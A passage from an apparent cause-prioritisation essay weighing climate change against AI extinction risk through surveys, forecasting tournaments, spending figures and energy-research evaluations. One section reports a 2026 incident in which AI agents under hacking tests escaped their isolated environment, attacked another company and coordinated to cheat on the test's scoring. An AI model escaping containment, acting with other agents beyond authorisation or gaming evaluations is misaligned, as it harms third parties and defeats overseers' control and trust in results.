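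The indirect risk comes largely through war. *Climate as a Risk Factor for Armed Conflict* (Mach and colleagues, 2019) surveyed eleven experts, who thought that climate had influenced between 3 and 20 per cent of the risk of armed conflict over the past century. They gave a 26 per cent chance that 4°C of warming would raise the risk substantially. But they were judging conflict within countries, which is very different from nuclear war. Suppose warming raised the chance of a war between great powers this century by two percentage points, and one such war in 1,000 ended in extinction. Warming would then add 1 in 50,000 to the risk of extinction. Both inputs are invented, and choosing others could change the result a hundredfold. 80,000 Hours thinks that, even with the indirect routes included, climate change is less than a tenth as likely to cause extinction as nuclear war or pandemics.

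Luke Kemp and co-authors object that low estimates like these have little research behind them. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), they argue that climate science has concentrated on warming of 1.5°C and 2°C and neglected what would happen above 3°C. They want more study of how famine, extreme weather, conflict and disease could set each other off, as when a failed harvest leads to export bans and then to riots in importing countries. In one scenario with high emissions and a fast-growing population, about 2 billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with about 30 million now.

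Burgess and colleagues replied the same year in *Catastrophic Climate Risks Should Be Neither Understated nor Overstated*, pointing out that thousands of studies already use an emissions scenario with more warming than is likely. Both sides seem to be partly right, since a study can assume extreme warming without examining how governments or food markets would break down. If Kemp and colleagues are right about the gap, we should be less sure of a figure such as 1 in 100,000, but it doesn't follow that the true risk is high.

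### Dirty air and lack of energy

Cheaper clean energy would also prevent harm unrelated to warming. MacAskill uses a figure of 3.6 million deaths a year from fossil-fuel pollution, which is near the middle of a wide range of estimates. McDuffie and colleagues (2021) attributed about 1 million deaths a year to burning fossil fuels, while Lelieveld and colleagues (2023), in *Air Pollution Deaths Attributable to Fossil Fuels*, estimated about 5.1 million. The estimates differ largely because researchers are unsure how steeply the risk of death rises with the amount of fine particles in the air.

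Dirty air kills 3.6 million people a year. At that rate, it would kill as many people in 23 years as heat does by 2100 on Bressler's hottest path. On this evidence, coal's soot gives a donor who cares mainly about people alive today a stronger reason to replace it than its carbon does. But chimney filters remove much of the soot without cutting carbon, so the deaths that replacing coal would prevent can't all be credited to clean energy research.

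Energy poverty has fallen since Ackva and colleagues wrote that about 1 billion people lacked electricity and almost 3 billion cooked with biomass. *Tracking SDG7* (2025), an annual report by the World Bank, the International Energy Agency and others, counted 666 million people without electricity in 2023 and about 2.1 billion who cooked with polluting fuels. The World Health Organization attributes about 2.9 million deaths a year to smoke in the home. Better technology would help, but families that cook with wood usually can't afford the gas or electric stoves already on sale.

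### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project, has run the best-known series of surveys on AI risk. Its *FAQ* lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The main question, which sets no deadline, is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 the median answer among 1,321 researchers was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

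AI Impacts ran the latest round of its survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio describes them in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading AI venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, leaving 1,580 respondents after the team removed those invited by mistake. The median answer to the main question doubled to 10 per cent, while the mean rose only to 18.3 per cent.

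The doubling of the median overstates how much opinion changed. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent when a fairly small share of respondents raise their estimates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that in the 2023 round, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In the new round, 51 per cent did, across three versions of the question.

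Small changes in the wording of survey questions can change the answers a good deal. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely extinction or disempowerment was specifically from humans' inability to control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10 per cent, twice the median for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances of any kind, although a narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. In the latest round, two ways of asking when machines would be able to do all human work gave dates 56 years apart.

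Portfolio notes that the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less. The low response rate could push the result either way, since people who worry about AI may be keener to reply, but so may those who are tired of hearing about extinction. Self-selection is more obvious in the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, whose average answer before the talks began was 50.5 per cent.

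Staff at AI companies sometimes give their own estimates too. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gives a figure of about one in two, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, which reports on a series of filmed interviews. The organisers admit that their sample is not representative. Staff like these know the technology better than most survey respondents, but many chose their jobs because they were already worried.

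*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. The result matches the latest human median, but this adds little evidence about the risk because language models learn from text that people wrote, including a great deal about these surveys.

### Tournaments and expert panels

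The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022, required much more effort than a survey, in which a respondent may spend less than a minute on a question. Karger and colleagues, who describe the tournament in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. The participants made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams and revised them. Because nobody could be rewarded after extinction for having forecast it correctly, the organisers rewarded participants on the long-range questions for predicting the others' answers.

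The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Months of argument did little to close this eightfold gap.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, later tried to find out why. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg and colleagues had eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics discuss the subject for weeks. At the end, the median worried participant still gave about a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic 0.12 per cent. The two groups were much closer on the chance of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, at about 40 and 30 per cent. So much of the dispute is about how quickly AI will transform the world and whether people will have time to respond.

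Short-term results have not shown which side to trust. By 2025 the institute could check some of the tournament's early forecasts, and across those questions the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6 per cent, but AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

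The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a round held in May and June 2026. One question was about AI causing the deaths of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, a threshold the 2022 tournament also used.

| Who answered | Outcome by 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 3% |
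| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2.1% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 10% |

In 2022 the AI experts thought extinction was a quarter as likely as a catastrophe of this size. If the same ratio holds for the 2026 panel, its figures imply an extinction risk of about 0.5 per cent with slow progress and 2.5 per cent with rapid progress. The panel did not give these numbers itself.

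People who doubt that AI will kill everyone may still expect serious accidents. The panel's superforecasters estimated a 70 per cent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, and the experts estimated 62 per cent. Some forecasters expect such an event to frighten governments into acting before anything worse happens. That would make extinction less likely, provided the first disaster is small enough to learn from.

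Headlines about "catastrophic" AI risk often refer to events much smaller than human extinction. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports on a panel of 272 experts convened by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The panel used the Delphi method, in which experts rate each risk anonymously, read one another's reasons and then rate it again. It gave 18 of 24 types of risk more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. But a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, so the result provides very little evidence about the risk of extinction.

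### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) when they escaped their isolated environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. According to SMARTmania's summary of an investigation by two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and to cheat on it.

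The incident is strong evidence that AI systems will go beyond their instructions outside contrived experiments too. It also shows that many agents can work together on something nobody authorised. But the agents were trying to get a better test score, nobody died, and people regained control. There is no sensible way to estimate the probability of extinction from one such attack, or from several.

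The two latest expert surveys don't show how far the attack has changed opinion, because AI Impacts questioned its respondents in December 2024 and the Forecasting Research Institute closed its round about a month before the attack. In November 2026 Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reported a newspaper poll of 50 researchers and experts in the Nordic countries, who were still divided. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050 at 60 to 80 per cent. Others called the evidence very weak, and a third group thought nobody knew enough to give a number.

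### Comparing the two kinds of evidence

Climate scientists can test their models against the temperature record every year and can explain the ranges they give. The economists who build on their work have weaker data but can still find mistakes, as the retraction in 2025 showed. No similar check exists for forecasts of extinction from AI. A well-informed and honest group can still be wrong by a factor of ten, and at least one side in the 2024 discussions must have been wrong by that much.

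With about 8 billion people alive, a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction from AI amounts to 30 million expected deaths, and a 3 per cent chance to 240 million. The interpolation from Bressler's results gives 17 to 26 million deaths from heat on current policies. Air pollution would add about 270 million if it went on killing 3.6 million people a year until 2100, though that toll will probably fall as countries clean up their air. So if only deaths in this century count, the harm from fossil fuels is roughly as large as the expected harm from AI, and it could be several times larger on the superforecasters' figure of 0.38 per cent. However, pollution mostly kills older people, who lose fewer years of life on average than people would in a catastrophe that killed everyone.

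The comparison changes greatly for someone who gives great weight to future generations, because the chance of extinction or permanent collapse then matters most. The tournament's lower figure for AI, 0.38 per cent, is about four times Ord's figure for climate change, while the experts' 3 per cent is 3,000 times Halstead's best guess. AI comes out as the larger risk in both cases, but a funder deciding how much more to spend on it would act very differently on a ratio of four than on a ratio of 3,000.

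Doubts about the surveys do not justify setting the risk from AI at zero. If a funder gives the experts' 3 per cent only a one-in-ten chance of being about right, and considers the danger negligible otherwise, the risk works out to about 0.3 per cent. That is still three times Ord's estimate for climate change.

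## Spending records and what counts as neglected

Climate finance of all kinds totals about $2 trillion a year worldwide, but governments spend only about $43 billion a year on low-carbon energy research. AI safety work has no official accounts, only rough headcounts. The choice among these figures can change the result of a comparison between the two causes more than a hundredfold.

### Climate finance

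The Climate Policy Initiative, a research and advisory organisation, publishes the best-known count of all climate finance. Its *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) gives a preliminary total of $2.06 trillion for 2025 and a firmer $2.01 trillion for 2024. These totals include new public and private investment that lowers emissions or helps people adapt to warming, along with spending on policy and training. They exclude resales of existing assets, as well as guarantees and insurance, which may never pay out.

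Much of this money has little to do with concern for the climate. Households spent $333 billion of the 2024 total on items such as electric cars, heat pumps and rooftop solar panels. A family's electric car counts as climate finance even if they bought it only because it is cheap to run. Banks and companies expect their money back with a profit, and only $134 billion of the total came as grants.

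Ackva and colleagues argue that measuring how much the world spends on cutting emissions would require a comparison with a world in which nobody cared about the climate. Since no such world exists, writers on cause prioritisation have used figures from $10 billion to $1 trillion a year, and all of them concluded that climate change was not neglected. India has also objected to the headline total of $2 trillion. Its government's submission to the United Nations climate body, *Methodological Considerations on the Climate Policy Initiative's Global Landscape of Climate Finance*, calls for a closer look at the scope, methods and data behind that figure.

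Changes in counting affect the trend too. When 80,000 Hours demoted climate change in 2024, it cited a rise from about $640 billion a year in 2019/20 to $1.265 trillion in the next estimate, which covered 2021 and 2022. The 2026 edition puts 2020 alone at about $1.0 trillion and the average for 2021 and 2022 at about $1.45 trillion. By these newer figures, climate finance grew by roughly 45 per cent over that period, so much of the apparent doubling came from better counting. Annual growth has since slowed, from 30 per cent in 2021 to 6 per cent in 2024 and about 2.5 per cent in 2025.

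### Deployment subsidies and energy research

Let's Fund's *Clean Energy Innovation Policy*, an appeal for donations to an American think tank, used figures from around 2017 to put deployment subsidies at $140 billion a year and public clean energy research at $22 billion. That is a ratio of more than six to one, and the paper said that analysts favour something closer to one to one.

According to *Government energy spending*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), budget revisions in 2025 cut governments' planned energy spending by an average of $110 billion a year to the end of the decade. Allocations are still more than double their level in the late 2010s. The cut is twice all public spending on energy research, so most of it must fall elsewhere.

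The IEA's *The State of Energy Innovation 2026* (2026), the newest detailed count of research spending, puts public spending on energy research at $55 billion in 2024, 70 per cent more than in 2015 after inflation. About 78 per cent of that, or $43 billion, went to low-emissions technologies. An earlier IEA figure, in the *Energy Technology RD&D Budgets Data Explorer*, was $35.5 billion for 2022. Public spending on low-carbon research has therefore nearly doubled since Let's Fund called it neglected, though inflation and revised data account for part of the rise. If returns are logarithmic, that increase has roughly halved the value of the next dollar.

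The IEA includes demonstration projects but leaves out loans, guarantees and tax breaks, which add billions of dollars a year. The line between research and deployment is not clear. When the European Commission recently revised its data, the 2023 total for research funded by the EU budget rose from $2.9 billion to $9.2 billion. Part of the increase is money for a large fusion experiment, but part is support for factories making early commercial products and payments for hydrogen not yet produced, which many people would call deployment.

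Companies in energy-related industries spent more than $160 billion on energy research in 2024. Carmakers spent about $85 billion of this, and the total also includes research by oil and gas companies. Venture capital firms put another $27 billion into energy start-ups in 2025. These sums can't simply be added to the public total, because some Chinese state-owned companies may appear in both the public and the corporate figures. Corporate research goes mostly to improving existing products, whereas governments take on more of the early work that might fail.

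China's public energy research budget is about as large as Europe's, which was $19 billion in 2024, and makes up roughly a third of the world total, although much of the Chinese money comes from state-owned companies. The IEA's *World Energy Investment 2026* (2026) describes China as the leader in public funding and the United States as the centre for venture capital. Chinese companies do 60 per cent of the world's corporate research on energy supply and infrastructure. An American or European donor who looks only at domestic budgets will therefore overestimate how neglected the field is.

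### Cuts and new commitments

The US federal budget for energy research fell by 8 per cent in 2025. According to the IEA, the government also paused or cancelled some budgeted spending while it reviewed its priorities, which left some researchers and project developers short of money. The IEA thinks the fall may be temporary, because the government may move some of the money to new priorities. Worldwide, public spending on energy research fell by only about 2 per cent in 2025.

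Under logarithmic returns, a 2 per cent fall in spending makes the next dollar about 2 per cent more valuable, which is too little to justify changing causes. But the formula applies to the field as a whole and doesn't show how cuts affect particular projects. Several first-of-a-kind plants for making steel with almost no emissions or removing carbon dioxide from the air needed emergency funding or cut jobs in 2025. A grant that keeps such a plant open can save work that others have already funded, so it may do far more good than the average grant in the field.

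Japan has a $75 billion fund for its move to cleaner industry, part of which pays for research, and fusion start-ups have raised $10 billion since 2020. Even so, the IEA's member countries together spend only about 0.05 per cent of their income on public energy research, down from 0.1 per cent in 1980, after the oil shocks.

Philanthropic spending is much smaller. 80,000 Hours puts all climate philanthropy at $6 billion to $10 billion a year. Only some of that goes to innovation policy, the attempt to get governments to spend more on energy research or spend the money better. Let's Fund sought $1 million for this work and raised it. Some years ago, Ackva and colleagues described such advocacy as relatively neglected. It includes defending existing budgets. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, directs tens of millions of dollars to climate work, and its *When the World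 Changes, So Should Our Priorities* mentions grants to protect important programmes at the US Department of Energy.

### People and money in AI safety

No official body collects data on AI safety budgets as the IEA does for energy research, so the usual substitute is a headcount. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) and control (preventing harm from systems that don't). It puts the number in the tens for many other AI risks. By comparison, it thinks fewer than 10,000 researchers work on building the most advanced AI systems.

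A generous guess is that 10,000 people work on AI risk in any form. If each costs $300,000 a year, including office space and some computing, the total is $3 billion a year, of which the 1,000 people in alignment and control account for $300 million. The cost per person is also a guess. Researchers who run large experiments could easily cost $1 million each, and if everyone did, the totals would be $10 billion and $1 billion.

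Philanthropic grants are the easiest part of spending on AI existential risk to count, because a foundation can say who received a grant and what it was for. A government institute that tests AI systems may spend much of its time on the risk of fraud or hacking, which matters even if extinction is not a realistic danger, so anyone counting the spending has to decide how much of the institute's budget to include.

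Spending inside AI companies is the hardest to classify. Training a system to follow instructions makes it safer and easier to sell. Engineers who stop outsiders from stealing a system protect both the public and the company's profits. An experiment may serve a safety team and a product team, with no obvious way to divide the cost of the computing between them.

Suppose a company has 100 people on a safety team and another 400 who train its systems to behave as customers want. An outsider could count 100 or 500 safety staff, and the field would look five times as neglected on the first count as on the second. 80,000 Hours' rule of counting only direct work is reasonable, as long as its users also lower their estimate of solvability to account for the indirect work. Otherwise the calculation ignores the 400 people, even though they may solve part of the problem.

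Spending on energy research is also hard to separate from other research spending. Volkswagen spends about $23 billion a year on research, but that includes work on driver comfort and software as well as engines and batteries. The IEA estimates the energy share because companies do not break down their research budgets by technology.

### How the denominator changes the result

Under logarithmic returns, the value of the next dollar is scale times solvability divided by current spending. Replacing $1.265 trillion with $22 billion, with everything else held fixed, therefore multiplies that value by about 57. Those two figures come from different years. With 2022 figures for both, about $1.6 trillion and $35.5 billion, the multiplier is 45, and for 2024 it is 47.

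The table shows the same grant as a share of different spending totals, with the 2024 figure for all climate finance as the baseline.

| What counts as existing spending | Dollars a year | Apparent value of the next dollar |
|---|---|---|
| All climate finance | $2.01 trillion | 1 |
| Public and corporate energy research plus venture capital | about $242 billion | 8 |
| Public energy research | $55 billion | 37 |
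| Public low-carbon research | $43 billion | 47 |
| Climate philanthropy | $6–10 billion | 200–330 |

The grant does the same good whichever row of spending figures its donor uses. If the donor switches to a row with less spending, the estimate of scale has to shrink too, so any apparent gain from the switch is misleading. Clean energy research can remove only part of the harm from climate change. A cheaper solar panel prevents no emissions until someone installs it, and carbon taxes or forest protection can cut emissions without new energy technology.

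Let *f* be the share of the total achievable benefit that comes from research. Public low-carbon research amounts to about 2 per cent of climate finance, so narrowing the problem to research divides spending by 47 and multiplies scale by *f*. If solvability stays the same, the value of the next dollar changes by a factor of 47 × *f*. This factor is about 1 when *f* is 2 per cent, so research is a better use of money than climate spending in general only if its share of the benefit is larger than its share of the money. If research produces 20 per cent of the benefit, the next dollar spent on it does about nine times as much good as the climate-wide figure suggests.

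Research probably accounts for more than 2 per cent. Between 2010 and 2024, the cost of solar electricity fell by around 90 per cent and that of battery storage by 93 per cent, and public laboratories had done much of the early work. But factories also became more efficient as they grew, helped by deployment subsidies. Crediting the whole fall in costs to both research and deployment would be double counting.

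The same adjustment applies to AI safety work. Counting only the 1,000 people in alignment and control, instead of an assumed 10,000 in the whole field, makes the next dollar look ten times as valuable. But alignment and control do not address every route to catastrophe, such as a dictator using an obedient AI system to seize power permanently. If they address half of the total risk, the next dollar is five times as valuable. A risk with only 50 people working on it looks 200 times as neglected as the whole field, but if it makes up 1 per cent of the danger, the next dollar spent on it is only twice as valuable.

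Comparing a broad spending figure for one cause with a narrow figure for the other can greatly distort the result. All climate finance is about 6,700 times the $300 million estimated for AI alignment and control. Public spending on low-carbon research is about 143 times that estimate and about 14 times the $3 billion assumed for AI risk as a whole. If the AI estimates assume $1 million per person working in the field, the last two ratios fall to about 43 and 4.

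The most sensible ratio for a funder of energy research to use is probably between 4 and 143, which still favours AI safety. Suppose that the parts of the two problems these workers can affect are equal in scale, and that doubling public energy research would solve 5 per cent of its part. At a ratio of 14, AI safety would be the better use of money if doubling work on it solved more than about 0.35 per cent of its part. At a ratio of 143, the threshold would be 0.035 per cent. Someone who believes that present methods won't work on far more capable systems could reasonably expect doubling to solve less than either threshold.

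### Whether a small budget is a good sign

80,000 Hours argues that, all else being equal, the 100,000th person to work on a problem will probably achieve less than the 100th. If returns are logarithmic, the 100,000th would achieve a thousandth as much. But all else is seldom equal, because people choose where to put money and time partly based on what they can achieve there. In 2025, for example, delays and cancellations lowered expectations for low-emissions hydrogen. If investors leave for that reason, the field becomes more neglected because its prospects have got worse. A donor would need a reason to think the investors were wrong before treating their departure as an opportunity.

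Funding can also fall for reasons unrelated to a technology's promise. Venture capital for energy start-ups fell for the third year running in 2025. The IEA attributes this partly to higher interest rates and partly to competition from AI companies, whose share of all venture capital rose to almost 30 per cent.

Geothermal energy also shows that private investors can ignore a field for decades before it pays off. Governments funded nearly all the early work on its newer forms from the 1970s to the 2010s, and large private investments are only now arriving. But this example alone is weak evidence for backing neglected technologies, since people remember the few that succeeded.

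80,000 Hours believes that the pioneers of AI safety had an unusually large effect, partly because almost nobody else was working on it. That may be true, but the field is famous because AI advanced so quickly. Finding out whether people who enter neglected fields usually have a large effect would also require studying the small fields of ten years ago that never became important.

Asking why the money is missing is a more useful test. Ackva and colleagues explain why energy innovation could lack funding even if its prospects are good. Energy is a commodity, so buyers will rarely pay extra for power from a new kind of plant. A few large companies with long-lived equipment dominate many energy markets, and makers of existing technologies lobby for deployment subsidies. Some campaigners also distrust talk of innovation because opponents of climate policy have used it as an excuse for delay.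 If this explanation is right, good projects can go without money for a long time. But Ackva and colleagues wrote it before the recent growth in research budgets, so it is a better guide to why the field was neglected than to how neglected it is now.

A small grant can also be more valuable in a field where a lot of money is already being spent. The world invested $954 billion in clean energy systems in 2024, so a discovery that made the same equipment 1 per cent cheaper would save about $9.5 billion a year. It could spread quickly because the factories, installers and customers already exist. A grant can also multiply its effect if it leads a government to enlarge its research budget. AI safety researchers have a similar advantage, since only a few companies build the most advanced systems and a method they all adopted would reach most of those systems. But an energy company has a more obvious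 reason to buy cheaper equipment than an AI company has to adopt a safety method that slows it down.

A well-funded field can also contain underfunded areas. Energy, transport and buildings received nearly 95 per cent of the money for cutting emissions in 2024, while industry received $29 billion. Founders Pledge calls the climate field as a whole "crowded and well-capitalized" but sees neglected areas of innovation, especially in sectors where emissions are hard to cut. A donor can tell very little from the $2 trillion total about whether work on cleaner cement is neglected.

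Even a precise figure for current spending would not show how other donors respond when a new one arrives. According to Founders Pledge, other donors largely made up for Bill Gates's withdrawal from climate philanthropy in 2025, and many of the projects he had supported continued elsewhere. If others would replace 80 cents of every dollar that a donor withheld from a project, the donor's dollar adds only 20 cents to it. The grant frees those donors to spend the other 80 cents elsewhere, so its value depends heavily on what they fund instead.

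## Studies of what additional research money achieves

Economists have studied the effects of energy research funding with several methods, the most convincing of which compares firms that narrowly won a grant with firms that narrowly missed one. There are no comparable studies of AI safety funding. AI safety researchers can measure how often a model misbehaves before and after a change in its training, but that is much narrower than measuring whether a grant made the world safer.

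### Grants to small energy firms

The US Department of Energy gives research grants to small firms in two stages. In 2013 a Phase 1 grant paid up to $150,000 for about nine months of work to show that an idea could succeed. Winners could then apply for a Phase 2 grant of up to $1 million over two years. Simply comparing winners with losers would overstate the grants' effect, because officials try to pick the better firms.

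Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, used a method called regression discontinuity to separate the effect of the money from differences between the firms. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing where the cutoff would fall. There were eleven applicants on average, and a separate office then set the cutoff, usually allowing one or two awards. Firms just above and just below the cutoff should be similar, so the money is probably the reason for any large difference in how they do later. Howell had data on over 4,500 firms that applied between 1995 and 2013.

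Phase 1 grants increased the winning firms' later patents, weighted by how often other patents cited them, by about 250 per cent relative to an average of 12. The firms also had about 19 per cent more employees and 15 per cent more revenue than they would have had without the grants. An early draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), reported that a grant raised a firm's chance of getting venture capital from 10 to 19 per cent. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) concludes that the effect probably did not come from investors treating the award as evidence of a firm's quality.

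The size of the effect on patents is much less certain than its direction. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe Howell's 2017 result as an increase of at least 30 per cent. A 250 per cent rise from an average of 12 citation-weighted patents would mean 30 extra, or $5,000 of grant money for each. A 30 per cent rise would mean 3.6 extra, at about $42,000 each.

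The larger Phase 2 grants look worse. They doubled citation-weighted patents from an average of 20, at $50,000 for each additional one, and had no clear effect on employment or revenue. That estimate is probably too favourable, because Phase 2 competitions had too few applicants for a comparison around the cutoff and Howell had to compare winners with losers in general. She adds in *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary of her work for the National Bureau of Economic Research, that almost 40 per cent of Phase 1 winners never applied for Phase 2, and that those that did seem to have been the weaker firms. The effect of Phase 1 grants on patents also fell by 20 per cent for each earlier award a firm had won. A department with more money would probably get more from small first grants to new firms than from larger grants to its regular winners.

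Regression discontinuity is especially useful for estimating marginal value. With a slightly bigger budget, the department would fund the firms just below the cutoff, and Howell's comparison estimates what a grant would do for firms like those. Most other evidence on energy research gives an average over everything a programme did.

Howell's results also cover fossil energy, because one of the two offices she studied funds it. One of that office's competitions was for better ways to extract oil from tar sands. Older research on small-business grants was less encouraging. In a study cited in slides Howell presented to the National Academies, Wallsten compared 367 winners with 90 rejected applicants from the early 1990s. He found that the grants displaced private research spending and had no measurable effect on employment. Howell's comparison is much better, but Wallsten's result is a reason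 not to assume that every grant programme works as well as Phase 1.

A grant winner's success could also help or hurt other firms. Myers and Lanahan (2022) measured this in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D* by using differences in state funding. Some American states add their own money to federal grants, so similar firms can receive different sums just because of where they are. According to the National Academies, Myers and Lanahan matched the text of grants to classes of patents, which let them count patents by any inventor in a field, including people who never cited the grant winner. This gave their ratio of three patents by others for every patent by a recipient.

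About 60 per cent of those spillovers stayed in the United States, so a government that counts only domestic benefits will spend too little. Many of the spillovers were in technologies quite different from the ones the grants had targeted, so a donor who wants lower emissions, rather than more invention of any kind, can't count them all.

### Reviews of past programmes

Another way to judge research spending is to start from technologies already in use and ask what people would have used without that spending. The U.S. Department of Energy (2025) has paid independent evaluators to do this for several of its programmes.

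*Evaluating the economic return to public wind energy research and development* covers US federal wind research from 1976 to 2017. It counts energy savings and the health benefits of cleaner air over the working life of the wind farms built in those years. At a 3 per cent discount rate, benefits exceeded costs by $31.4 billion, a ratio of 18 to 1. These figures imply that the research cost about $1.8 billion. The ratio leaves out the value of avoided carbon dioxide, so it is too low on that count.

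The ratio may also be too high because Denmark was supporting wind power too, and its manufacturers became world leaders. American research may only have brought better turbines a few years sooner. The evaluators can't observe how many years, so they have to make a judgement, which can change the ratio a lot.

The choice of projects matters at least as much. In 2001 the National Research Council reviewed 17 Department of Energy projects on energy efficiency. *Efficiency efforts are paying off* (2001), in the trade publication ACHR News, reports that they cost $1.6 billion and produced a net benefit of about $30 billion, a ratio of about 20 to 1. But the department had spent $7.3 billion on efficiency over 22 years, and if the other $5.7 billion achieved nothing, the ratio for the whole programme falls to about 4 to 1. The greatest payoff came from three projects, on refrigerator compressors,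 fluorescent lighting and window glass, which together cost $11 million. The council also credited the federal standards that ensured people would adopt the new products.

In *Retrospective benefit-cost evaluation of DOE investment in photovoltaic energy systems*, O'Connor, Loomis and Braun (2010) sensibly compare the benefits of a few solar technologies with the cost of the whole group of projects, including those whose benefits they didn't measure. This gives a lower bound on the group's average return, which may differ from the return on additional money.

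The average return on past projects overstates the value of the next dollar more if funders can tell good projects from bad ones in advance, because they can fund the best first. Suppose they do, and five equally expensive projects return $60, $30, $15, $7.50 and $3.75 per dollar. The average is about $23, but if returns keep halving, the sixth project returns less than $2. If nobody can tell the projects apart beforehand, the next one is as likely as any earlier one to be the $60 success, and the average is a fair guide. The three cheap projects of 2001 suggest that funders can identify good projects only partly, since a department that could reliably spot them would have put more of its money into those three.

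### What experts expect from larger budgets

Researchers can also ask specialists what a bigger budget would achieve. In an expert elicitation, engineers and scientists estimate a range of costs for, say, solar power in 2030, then estimate it again assuming governments spend more. *Future Prospects for Energy Technologies*, by Verdolini, Diaz Anadón and colleagues, compares elicitations that each involved between 3 and 163 experts.

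Most experts expected costs to fall by 2030, and to fall further with more money, though possibly with diminishing returns. Nuclear power was the exception, with a median cost close to its 2010 level. Studies of the same technology gave quite different answers, partly because they asked about different budgets. A "high" solar budget was $342 million in one study and $4.09 billion in another.

To see what such an answer implies for solvability, suppose a tenfold larger budget would make a technology 20 per cent cheaper. A tenfold increase is a little over three doublings, so each doubling of the budget cuts the cost by about 6.5 per cent. Emissions could fall by much less than that, or by much more if the technology becomes cheaper than coal.

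Participants in elicitations tend to be overconfident and give ranges that are too narrow. The clearest example is solar power, where most elicitations took place before 2010 and the experts expected costs to keep falling at roughly their long-run rate. Verdolini and colleagues were unsure whether the steep fall after 2010 was lasting or temporary. Costs fell 90 per cent between 2010 and 2024, or roughly 15 per cent a year, so the experts do seem to have underestimated how fast they would fall.

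Gambhir (2021) points out that most elicitations ask experts how costs depend on research budgets, although deployment also makes technologies cheaper. Solar prices fell during an enormous expansion of Chinese factories, and nobody had asked the experts how that would affect prices. The fall therefore doesn't show that they underestimated research.

### Dividing the credit for cheap solar panels and batteries

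The usual way to describe falling costs is a learning curve:

unit cost = starting cost × (cumulative output)^−b

Each doubling of output cuts the cost by the same percentage, about 20 per cent if b is 0.32. The curve fits solar panels and batteries very well, and people often cite it as proof that deployment makes technology cheap.

Dugoua and Moscona show that solar costs fall as cumulative capacity grows, with a correlation of about −0.98, but that costs track the cumulative number of solar patents just as closely. Capacity and patents grew together for decades, so we can't tell from these correlations which of them lowered costs.

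Engineers have tried to separate the causes of the fall in solar panel prices by working out how much came from more efficient cells, using less silicon, cheaper materials and bigger factories, then asking what led to each change. In the studies of this kind that Dugoua and Moscona review, research was the most important single cause between 1980 and 2012. However, that includes private research, much of which companies did because subsidies for installing panels had created a market, so some of the fall attributed to research was also due to deployment.

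Lithium-ion battery prices fell by about 20 to 25 per cent for each doubling of output and by around 40 per cent for each doubling of patent filings. Both rates describe the same fall, so adding them would count it twice. If patent filings doubled fewer times than output while the price fell, their rate per doubling has to be higher, so the 40 per cent figure doesn't show that research is twice as effective as production at lowering prices.

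### How research subsidies can redirect invention

In 2012 Daron Acemoglu and three co-authors published a model that explains why the timing of research spending could matter so much. Firms in the model make goods with a clean input, a dirty input or both. Scientists choose which input to work on, and a successful scientist improves a machine and earns a monopoly on it for a while. They go where they expect more profit. Dugoua and Moscona write the comparison as a product of four terms:

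clean profit ÷ dirty profit = relative chance of success × price effect × market-size effect × productivity effect

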